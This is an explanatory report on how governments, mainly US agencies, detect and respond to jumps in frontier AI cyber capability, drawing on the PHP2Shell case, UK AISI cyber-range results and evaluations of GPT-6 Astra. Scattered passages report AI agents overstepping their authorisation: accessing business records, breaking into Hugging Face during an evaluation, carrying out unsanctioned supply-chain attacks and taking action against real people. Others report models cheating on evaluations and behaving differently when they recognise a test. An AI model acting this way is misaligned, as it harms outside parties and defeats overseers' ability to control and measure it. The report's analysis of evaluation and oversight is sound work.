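# Government coordination on frontier AI cyber capabilities: how agencies detect sudden advances and respond

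## What is a jump in AI cyber capability, and why does it concern governments?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. During 2026, the newest frontier models, many from the US companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, became good enough at computer security to find serious flaws in widely used software and help write code that exploits those flaws. Attackers and defenders can both use these skills. Governments are concerned because they run large networks and because the public expects them to help when banks, hospitals or airlines stop working.

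A capability jump is an increase in what models can do that is large or sudden enough to make existing defences or plans outdated. It is judged against the current state of defences, so even a modest gain in skill counts if it enables an attack that defenders had dismissed as too hard.

### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can abuse, an exploit is a working method of abusing it, and a patch is an update that fixes it. Two vulnerabilities in PHP, which the press named PHP2Shell, went from discovery to exploit to patch in 2026. PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk*.

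One of the two flaws arises when a PHP process runs out of memory. As Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains, the program then jumps straight to its clean-up routine. If it was building a piece of data at the time, the half-finished piece stays in memory, and the clean-up code treats it as complete. An attacker who sends a web request with exactly the right content can use that mistake to run commands on someone else's server ("remote code execution"), in this case without a password.

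It took two attempts to discover the memory problem, and the fullest timeline is in @IT's Japanese article *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*. In 2024 a developer under contract to the PHP project saw signs of the problem while fixing faults from an outside audit. Nobody had a concrete way to attack it, clearer problems took priority, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking compatibility with older code, so the discussion stalled. On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began a new audit, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported remote code execution from the same root cause. OpenAI pointed to that cause on the same day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported another route of attack on 24 August.

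AI saved the most labour in turning flaws into exploits. Mint reports that Wiz used frontier models to study the failures, turn complex memory errors into working attacks, and then test patches. At this stage the model helps attackers and defenders in the same way, because defenders also need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious and to check whether a patch stops it.

Someone who knows the software then has to check whether a report is right. In an earlier scanning project, described in the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), an engineer supplied findings from automated scans, along with small programs that reproduced each fault. The maintainers of each package then decided whether they had a security issue, an ordinary bug or an invalid report. AI both eases this work and adds to it. Between July and the PHP release, the project published 15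 vulnerabilities and, according to @IT, also dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. Tom's Hardware reports that the project has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The repair took ten weeks from the August report, even though it was a top priority. The project planned a release on 22 October under coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix or prepare for a danger before telling the public. Word leaked on 20 October. Calif then published a video of the exploit by mistake. Another company, Chainguard, shipped patched software early, which gave attackers a chance to study the fix before most users could install it. The project moved its release up to 21 October. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), The PHP Foundation told every PHP user to update at once.

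Installing the patch was the slowest part. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted tens of thousands of attack attempts in the first 45 minutes and later millions, according to a Guardian report cited in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. At the time, 73% of PHP installations ran versions without active support, Tom's Hardware reports. Practitioners told ITPro, in *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, that customers of shared hosting had to wait for their provider and that many teams could not tell whether they were safe even after patching, because version numbers were unreliable. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution. Patching in haste also carries a risk. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, traced some of the system failures of November 2026 to patches for flaws that AI had uncovered.

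AI considerably shortens the time it takes to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It shortens the time it takes to write patches somewhat, and the time it takes to install them hardly at all. Most government concern comes from this imbalance.

### Three kinds of jump

The PHP case is an example of the most familiar kind of jump, in which AI gets better at finding and exploiting flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that set off the policy debate in the spring of 2026, can find and exploit thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems and browsers, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Criminals have also begun to use AI for this. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that Google disrupted a group that had used an AI model to help uncover an unknown flaw in a system administration tool and was planning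 to exploit it on a large scale. The remedy is to patch the flaws, but it is hard to produce and install enough patches in time.

Another kind of jump is the ability to carry out a long attack without human help. Breaking into an organisation takes many steps, from first access to theft or damage, and skilled people have usually had to choose each one. A model that can carry out these steps in sequence lets a small group attack many targets at once. Testers measure this ability on a simulated network called a cyber range, but there is also evidence from real intrusions. Business Standard's *How AI-assisted cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure* reports that the FBI warned on 13 November about criminals who had used ARTEX, a framework for authorised security testing, to automate several stages of their attacks. Three days later, Google described attackers who had automated live intrusions.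 India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, found that AI tools had cut the time between first access and harm from days to a few hours in one campaign against financial firms. None of these cases shows a model working entirely alone. Patching is not a sufficient defence, because the attackers in India used compromised credentials, and even firms that had taken remedial measures reported new losses of this kind. Defenders also need to detect and contain intruders within hours.

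Jumps in cryptography are rarer, and the weaknesses they expose take longer to fix. Cryptography scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it, and it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve fast enough. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks found by AI on HAWK, a candidate method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a common cipher. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on the mathematics of lattices (grids of points in many dimensions), which underlies two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. None of these results affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

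If a standard cryptographic algorithm did fail, organisations would have to update many applications and devices separately because each carries its own copy of the cryptography, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains. US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up encryption keys, and until 2035 for the rest. A failure can also expose data collected before it happened. Foreign intelligence services collect encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later".

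### Telling a jump from steady progress or publicity

A government would want to give an older and a newer model the same task, with the same tools and the same amount of expert help, and check whether the newer model performs better than the earlier trend would predict. The PHP case is only a rough version of this comparison. In 2024, reviewers judged some of the underlying faults too complex to exploit, but in 2026 Calif had a remote attack twelve days after starting its audit. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". However, nobody seems to have tried very hard in 2024, when there was no apparent attack route and other work took priority, so greater effort may explain part of the difference.

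It is just as hard to tell how much of the work people did. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. Mint credits the discovery to Wiz, and Tom's Hardware credits it to an OpenAI model. WIRED's account, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, says Calif found them first, using both AI tools from an OpenAI programme and human expertise. A consultant told ITPro that a person had decided where to look. The claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did is also uncertain, because Amazon detected attempted attacks before the official announcement. Amazon could not say how those attackers had learned of the flaws, though they may have learned from the leak. A careful reading is that AI made skilled people much faster at exploiting a known weak spot, which is enough to make a maintainer's plans out of date but falls short of AI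 finding such flaws unaided.

Independent reproduction is better evidence than a developer's announcement. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, checked what the lattice attack meant at the sizes used in practice. It found that the attack would need far more computing power than the best known attacks, which are already impractical. The group confirmed the mathematical advance and ruled out a present danger to the two standards, but it expects the attack to improve.

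Rumours outpaced both reviews. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) found that the people who spread the leak were roughly right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. They presented one configuration setting as the fix and left out the stopgap that worked. Speculation about broken encryption also spread for days before the lattice papers came out, and some experts told CNN that it had caused needless panic in boardrooms.

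Raw counts of flaws are also misleading. Researchers had published about 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, according to figures in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*. A model that finds thousands more changes little for an attacker unless some of them can be exploited in real, defended systems.

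### Why no single actor can respond alone

Developers are the first to learn what a new model can do, and sometimes what it has done. Anthropic showed its lattice results privately to several cryptographers before publishing them. CERT-In has described cases, reported by Business Standard, in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation during research and accessed business records. The affected organisations had not noticed, and the incidents became known only because the AI companies disclosed them.

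A developer cannot repair a hospital's server, though. The operators who own the exposed systems have to test and install each patch, and only they know which services they can safely interrupt. Government agencies have intelligence about hostile states and criminals, and legal powers over their own networks and some private ones. Companies gather intelligence too, as Amazon's early sighting of the PHP attacks showed, but agencies can combine what companies see with classified reports.

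Finance ministries are concerned because banks depend on the same few suppliers as everyone else. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed less than 1% of Windows machines but still disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals worldwide. A bank that has patched all its own systems may be unable to make payments if a shared provider fails. The Business Times reports that after the outages of November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, asked lenders about the impact.

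Responding to a jump involves five tasks. The first is noticing that a model can do something new, or that someone is already using it. The second is verifying, through tests or expert review, whether the claim is true and how broadly it applies. The third is deciding what to do, how urgently, and who leads. The fourth is warning those who can act, and then the public. The fifth is repair, which means removing or containing the weakness on every system that has it.

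An organisation can do one of these tasks well and fail at another. The PHP project noticed its flaw in 2024 but did not decide what to do about it, which it has since called an organisational failure. It verified the August reports well but then lost control of the warning. In Japan, the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, shared the alert on X. @IT's reporter thought this was useful because it reached executives who had never heard of PHP and gave engineers an argument for shutting services down to update them.

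### How alarming are recent models?

*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) acknowledges that some security experts have dismissed the panic over Mythos Preview and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 as premature. Sceptics can point out that three weeks after the PHP patch, despite millions of attempts, ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attacking a live server is harder than a demonstration suggests, partly because the attacker must know the exact version and build. Jake Williams of the consultancy Hunter Strategy expects more old bugs to surface but told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) argues that a mathematical breakthrough in cryptography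 does not necessarily break any system that people use.

Worried officials stress how little time they would have if the sceptics were wrong. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for action in the spring out of concern for critical infrastructure and the financial system, according to reporting that Frazier cites. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Sean Cairncross, who runs the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, accepts that AI mostly exposes problems that have gone unaddressed for decades, but he also told an industry summit that exploits once largely confined to sophisticated states are becoming widely accessible. The low number of PHP break-ins does not settle the question for worried officials, because it followed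 an emergency in which sites went offline and Cloudflare had firewall rules running nine hours before the announcement. In a joint statement with two other agencies on 2 December, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography from AI but still urged faster upgrades, because it expects criminals and hostile states to get the same capabilities.

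## How can a government find out that a model has made a jump?

How soon a government learns of a jump can depend on which of the developer's publications it reads, as the case of GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI gave the first public warning on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls Critical, at which a model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the warning on 1 September. Two days later, the company began releasing the model and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. An official who waited for the card would have learned of the danger 27 days after the first warning.

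The developer's internal tests are the earliest evidence about a particular model, but a government sees them only if the developer shares them. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra's release, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A government's own tests can come almost as early if an agreement with the developer gives it access before release. They also allow the same team to set the same task for models from rival companies. System cards arrive later and contain more detail, but the developer chooses the tests, and the first figures are not always final. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates in September, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

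Forecasts from trends give officials the longest notice. Officials can use them to estimate months ahead what models will be able to do, but not to predict which model will do it first or whether the next one will far exceed the trend.

Threat intelligence, such as the FBI's and Google's November warnings about automated intrusions, comes only after somebody has used a capability. It covers attacks on real, defended targets, but the AI's contribution to an intrusion is harder to work out. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, watched one model build on the progress a different model had already made inside a target. They warn that this could make it harder still to identify who was behind an attack.

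The number of published vulnerabilities is usually the slowest signal. In the PHP case, public entries would have shown nothing during the ten weeks between report and patch. The count also goes up when more people look for flaws, even if their tools are no better. Private reports to maintainers arrive sooner. A sudden run of flaws that experts had judged too hard to exploit would be stronger evidence of a jump than a larger total.

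### Inside a cyber-range test

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, the range that comes up most often in this debate. It simulates a company network with about 20 machines on four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. The model starts with some access to the network, as if someone had already broken in, and has to explore, collect what it needs and move from machine to machine until it controls the whole network. The designers divided this path into 32 steps and estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

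A language model cannot attack anything by itself, so testers connect it to a program that runs the commands it writes and returns the output to it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a research project with its own ranges, describes a typical arrangement. The attacking agent works from one machine with standard hacking tools. It gets the address of the entry point but no network map or passwords. It then repeatedly observes, plans and acts.

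UK AISI gave each of the leading models it tested ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or a billion in total. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the usual measure of how much computing a test may use.

UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is a joint assessment with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI testing body in the US Commerce Department. The testers disabled the system-level safeguards of the closed US models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The scores therefore measure capability, and an ordinary customer would get less help. The testers count how many attempts reach step 32 and average the number of steps completed over all attempts.

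The results in the table come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* in April, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May, and the joint assessment in July. The last column is calculated from the number of finished attempts.

| Model | Published (2026) | Attempts finished, of 10 | Average steps, of 32 | Plausible true success rate (95% interval) |
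|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 | 16 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 | 22 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 | not given | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 | not given | 7–65% |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 | 17 | 0–45% |
| Leading closed US models | July | 6 and 7 | 28.5 | 26–88% and 35–93% |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at some point in its training. Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

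### What ten attempts can and cannot show

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of finishing the range and that its attempts are independent. The probability of exactly *k* successes in ten attempts is C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. The interval in the table contains every value of *p* for which the observed score is plausible. Three successes in ten are plausible both for a model that finishes one time in fourteen and for one that finishes nearly two times in three.

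The increase from three successes in ten attempts in April to six in ten in May is weak evidence that the later checkpoint was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good, randomly splitting their nine successes and eleven failures into two groups of ten would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. With a hundred attempts per model, a 30% success rate would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 40%, but the test could use ten billion tokens.

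Other evidence makes a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also finished UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished the range before, and the April version had got stuck in it. Step counts are also useful evidence because they include progress made in failed attempts. In April, Mythos Preview got six steps further on average than Opus 4.6, the next best model.

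The exact success rate may matter less to a defender than whether it is above zero. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time and can try five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, five tries give about a 30% chance. These figures assume that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, which is true on a test range but not on a network where somebody is watching for alarms.

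### Doubling times

UK AISI also estimates how quickly models' cyber skill is growing, using a separate set of short, self-contained tasks, such as taking a program apart to find its weakness. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. UK AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon here is the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

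If horizons grow exponentially, the horizon after *t* months is H₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*), where H₀ is the starting value and *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated *d* at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to just under three hours at the first rate and almost six at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

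Leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. The measurement is weaker at the top of the scale, because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Once a model does that, researchers can tell from the collection that its horizon is long, but not how long.

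The estimate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable, then raised the cap to 50 million in *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer. The horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14, which is longer than any task in the May collection. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Governments that plan around a doubling time of 4.7 months are therefore probably underestimating how fast capabilities are growing for an attacker who can afford more computing.

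### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

As of 25 November, UK AISI's public posts included no range score for Astra and no newer doubling time. Governments may have unpublished results, because OpenAI said in August that it would test the model with government agencies. The public measurements of Astra's skill come from OpenAI and Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no flaws planted in advance, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. On longer attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. But Astra did little better at evasion (avoiding a target's defences), scoring 52% to Sol's 51%.

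OpenAI and Irregular got different results when they tested whether Astra can defeat hardened targets (systems with strong protections), the question that matters most for the Critical level. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without giving it any ideas or hints. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

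The set-ups may explain some of this difference. OpenAI let Astra use the web and run up to 64 helper agents at once, while Irregular tested without public internet access. The two may also define "hardened" differently. To settle the question, a government would need to run both set-ups on the same targets rather than choose the source it trusts more.

On 28 September, UK AISI did publish one finding on Astra, about its conduct. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software or services it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol tried to break into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. The scenarios were different, so both findings can be true, but a government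 that read only OpenAI's results would have seen only the more reassuring finding.

### Why tests miss jumps

Tests most often miss a jump because of weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to draw out what a model can do. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If UK AISI had stopped at 10 million in April, as it had with some older models, it would have recorded no completed attack by Mythos Preview and missed the clearest sign of the jump. This problem is fairly new. Older models soon got stuck, so extra tokens were mostly wasted, but AISI's work with Irregular found that since November 2025 the best models have been able to use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. OpenAI calls its own results a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out more capability.

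Tests can also hide jumps when models already solve nearly every task, because a much better model gets nearly the same score. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for its High level, one step below Critical, because they no longer distinguish between models. On a newer set of 22 targets, nearly all of which had flaws unknown to their makers, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. The choice of test can therefore determine whether the same two models look close together or far apart. A better average score can also hide declines on individual tasks. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so a government that checks a new model on a handful of favourite problems could easily pick ones on which it does worse.

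A test result applies to one version of a model. A Mythos Preview checkpoint failed on Cooling Tower in April, and a newer checkpoint with the same name finished both ranges in May. Testing only at launch would have missed this change. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic's partners also received the newer version.

Some models do harm before anyone outside the company can test them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and the early results on Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. A government that tests models only shortly before release does not observe those stages.

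Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can download and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI issued their assessment on 23 July, four days before that date. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so their overall estimate of its skill rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

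AISI estimates that the best open models now perform on cyber tasks like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. When a closed model makes a jump, officials can therefore expect an open model with similar cyber capabilities to be freely available within about half a year.

### Why tests overstate jumps

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a path through it. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access. AISI plans ranges with monitoring and live incident response, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* adds a second AI agent to defend the network. Ranges are also scarce because experts build them by hand. *RangeFactory* (2026) assembles them automatically and has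 produced 1,148, covering 287 different attack chains. Leading agents often broke into these networks but then failed to keep moving from machine to machine. Success on two ranges may therefore be a poor guide to success on a network that a model's testers did not design.

Some evidence comes from outside the ranges. UK AISI had several models look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform. AISI reports that one of them, using less than £150 in tokens, found a five-step chain that could have given an ordinary user access to other people's data. Nobody had planted the chain, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

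Models can also score well by recalling published flaws from their training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model has to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. On one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a version of the test with 20 flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this version, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

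Cheating has a similar effect, and in July AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber evaluations. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently than they would in real use, which can make the result too high or too low.

### A false alarm or a missed jump

Sceptics suspected that Mythos Preview was a false alarm. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects the public evidence and sets out one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. UK AISI's April and May scores support this, with three finished attempts each. But the match shows only that the two models were close, which could equally mean that people overrated Mythos Preview or that they underrated GPT-5.5. The second reading seems somewhat better because both models exceeded the earlier trends.

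False alarms waste money and disrupt work. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks in the summer, after the Hugging Face incident, and held back one large training run until 28 August. It also expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the work of defenders. For governments, a hurried patch can break a working system, and officials who have responded to one false alarm may be slower to respond to the next. Testing has also become risky. UK AISI gives models access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation.

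A missed jump usually does more harm than a false alarm, because attackers may get the capability while defenders still think they have time. Let *p* be the chance that the jump is real, M the net damage that early action would prevent if it is, and F the net harm from acting if it is not. Acting is better when *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × F, which is the same as *p* being greater than F / (F + M). If M is nine times F, a government should act once it thinks the chance of a real jump is above 10%.

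Nobody knows the true values of F and M, but the formula shows why the standard of proof should depend on the response. Running another fifty attempts on a range or quietly telling a few software maintainers takes little effort, so a weak signal is enough to justify either. Telling every hospital to patch over a weekend needs much better evidence. OpenAI took its first precautions with Astra on the grounds that it could not rule out the Critical level, 25 days before it was ready to say the model had reached that level.

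## Which US offices share responsibility, and what can each of them do?

A US official who concludes that a jump is probably real needs legal powers, technical staff and money to respond to it, and these belong to different offices. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, divides up most of the work. Under the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), every agency keeps its existing legal powers, and the work depends on money that Congress has approved. That money may be short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Treasury made no specific request in its 2027 budget for the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order told it to create.

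The order also forbids reading its section on frontier models as permission for mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so developers take part voluntarily. Within government, some offices lead a task and others only have to be consulted. A consulted office can object, but the lead office can go ahead unless the president steps in.

The table sets out the formal powers of the main offices in December 2026. "Order" means a binding instruction to people outside the office.

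| Office | Can see | Can order | Can pay for | Can only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Agencies' cyber plans and budget proposals | Nothing | Its own staff | Strategy, priorities and spending |
| National Security Council (NSC) staff | Intelligence and agency reports | Nothing without the president | Its own staff | Options for the president |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Civilian federal networks, reports from companies | Fixes on civilian federal networks | Defensive tools and services | Fixes for companies, states and infrastructure operators |
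| National Security Agency (NSA) | Foreign communications, classified model tests | Which models count as "covered"; some security measures on national security systems | Technical work, joint research | Defences for companies |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers share or publish | Nothing | Its own tests | Standards, conclusions from tests |
| Treasury | Threat reports from banks, financial intelligence | Sanctions, reports on suspicious payments | The clearinghouse, from existing funds | Defences for banks, order in which to repair flaws |
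| Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Banks' records, incident reports, some suppliers | Changes at the banks they supervise | Examinations; the Fed can also lend to banks | Fixes by companies outside their reach |
| National Economic Council (NEC) | Departments' economic assessments | Nothing | Its own staff | Economic policy |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy (the science office) | Agencies' research plans | Nothing | Its own staff | Research and technology policy |
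| Office of Management and Budget (the budget office) | Agencies' spending and requests | Security policy for civilian agencies, timing of spending | Nothing that Congress has not funded | The president's budget, to Congress |
| Director of National Intelligence (DNI) | Reports from all the intelligence agencies | Priorities for collecting intelligence | Intelligence programmes | Warnings to policymakers |

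Suppose a test shows that a new model can reliably break into a file-transfer program that federal agencies, banks and hospitals all use. The NSA's director can designate the model a covered frontier model, one whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold. The designation makes the model eligible for the voluntary early-access scheme but does not stop its release. CISA can order civilian agencies to patch or disconnect the program by a set date. Bank regulators can demand each bank's plan and compel changes if a bank is running unsafely. The hospitals get advice and perhaps free tools, because the order directs CISA to make its services easier for rural hospitals to obtain. None of the offices in the table can order the program's maker to write a patch.

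Export controls, which the order does not mention, give the government stronger power over the model itself. In June the Commerce Department used them to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a survey by Horizon, which places technology specialists in federal offices. The Congressional Research Service likewise says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such controls can limit who gets a model, but they do not fix the software flaws it could exploit.

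### Where the powers overlap

Some boundaries are fairly clear because they follow the type of network. CISA covers civilian agencies, and the Secretary of War covers the Pentagon's systems. An interagency committee sets policy for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military command, and the NSA's director is the "National Manager" for their security. This arrangement dates from a 1990 directive, but Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026) lists the first modernisation of this oversight in over 35 years among the administration's achievements. Older accounts of who commands whom on these systems may therefore be out of date.

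Responsibility for testing is divided much less clearly. Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead development of the classified benchmark, but the NSA's director alone designates models as covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser and CISA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, is only consulted. Yet CAISI holds the voluntary testing agreements with developers and publishes assessments, as it did for Kimi K3. The NSA and CAISI could test the same model and disagree, and only the NSA's finding would determine whether the model is covered.

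The case for the NSA is that it has some of the government's best cyber specialists and can compare a model's skills with what hostile states already do. The case against it is partly about openness, and OpenAI and others in industry have argued for keeping evaluation in a civilian agency, according to Horizon. The NSA's director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace, so the official who decides which models are dangerous also leads people who may want to use them. Still, the NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations.

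Responsibility for fixing software flaws is also split. Treasury leads the clearinghouse and CISA is consulted, although CISA has far more experience handling such flaws across the economy. If the clearinghouse ranks a flaw as urgent, CISA can instruct civilian agencies to act on that ranking, but for everyone else it is advice.

### The Office of the National Cyber Director

Congress created ONCD in 2021, after earlier attempts to put one person in charge of cyber policy did not last. As Frazier recounts, President George W. Bush gave the job to a White House coordinator, Barack Obama kept the post, and the first Trump administration abolished it in 2018. Two years later the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had asked for a national cyber strategy, recommended establishing the office by law. Jim Langevin, the congressman who championed it, argued that only a White House office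 with authority over policy and budgets across government could produce a coherent strategy.

The statute, section 1752 of the defence authorisation act for 2021, gave the office a broad remit but little power to give orders. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent. According to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*, the director is the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy, leads the coordination of national strategy and monitors how well agencies carry it out. The director's remit includes emerging technology that may "degrade the cybersecurity posture of the United States", so it covered a jump in AI capability before any executive order on the subject was drafted.

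The director can also review agencies' budget proposals and tell them whether the plans fit the national strategy, but cannot change the figures. The law doesn't reduce any agency head's operational authority or let the director run criminal investigations, military operations or intelligence work. If the director wants civilian agencies to patch within three days and CISA prefers three weeks, the director can argue for the shorter deadline and take the matter to the president, but CISA's deadline stands unless the president intervenes.

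John Costello and Mark Montgomery made this criticism when the office was new, arguing in an article that Frazier quotes that Congress had given the director functions and responsibilities but "few authorities independent of those already vested in the president". A director whom the president trusts can settle an argument by letting others know that the president agrees, but others can ignore a director who has the same legal powers without that trust. Frazier adds that the office has no authority to oversee cyber investments across the executive branch, so it cannot move money towards a new danger.

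Executive Order 14409 largely bears this out. It gives the national cyber director a role in five areas: the directives to civilian agencies, the clearinghouse, the search for grant money, the work on frontier models as a whole, and the designation of covered models. The director leads none of them. In the frontier-model section, the lead agencies consult the White House chief of staff through the director, so the director's role there depends on the standing of both officials. But according to Horizon, ONCD reportedly led much of the drafting, which gave it considerable influence over what the other agencies must do, even though it cannot instruct them.

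The office's small size also limits it. Frazier reports a budget for 85 full-time posts, with a proposed cut of $3 million, while Horizon puts the staff at "a few dozen". The figures may differ because some budgeted posts could be vacant. Even 85 people would be few for an office that has to follow every department's cyber programme and judge claims about new models.

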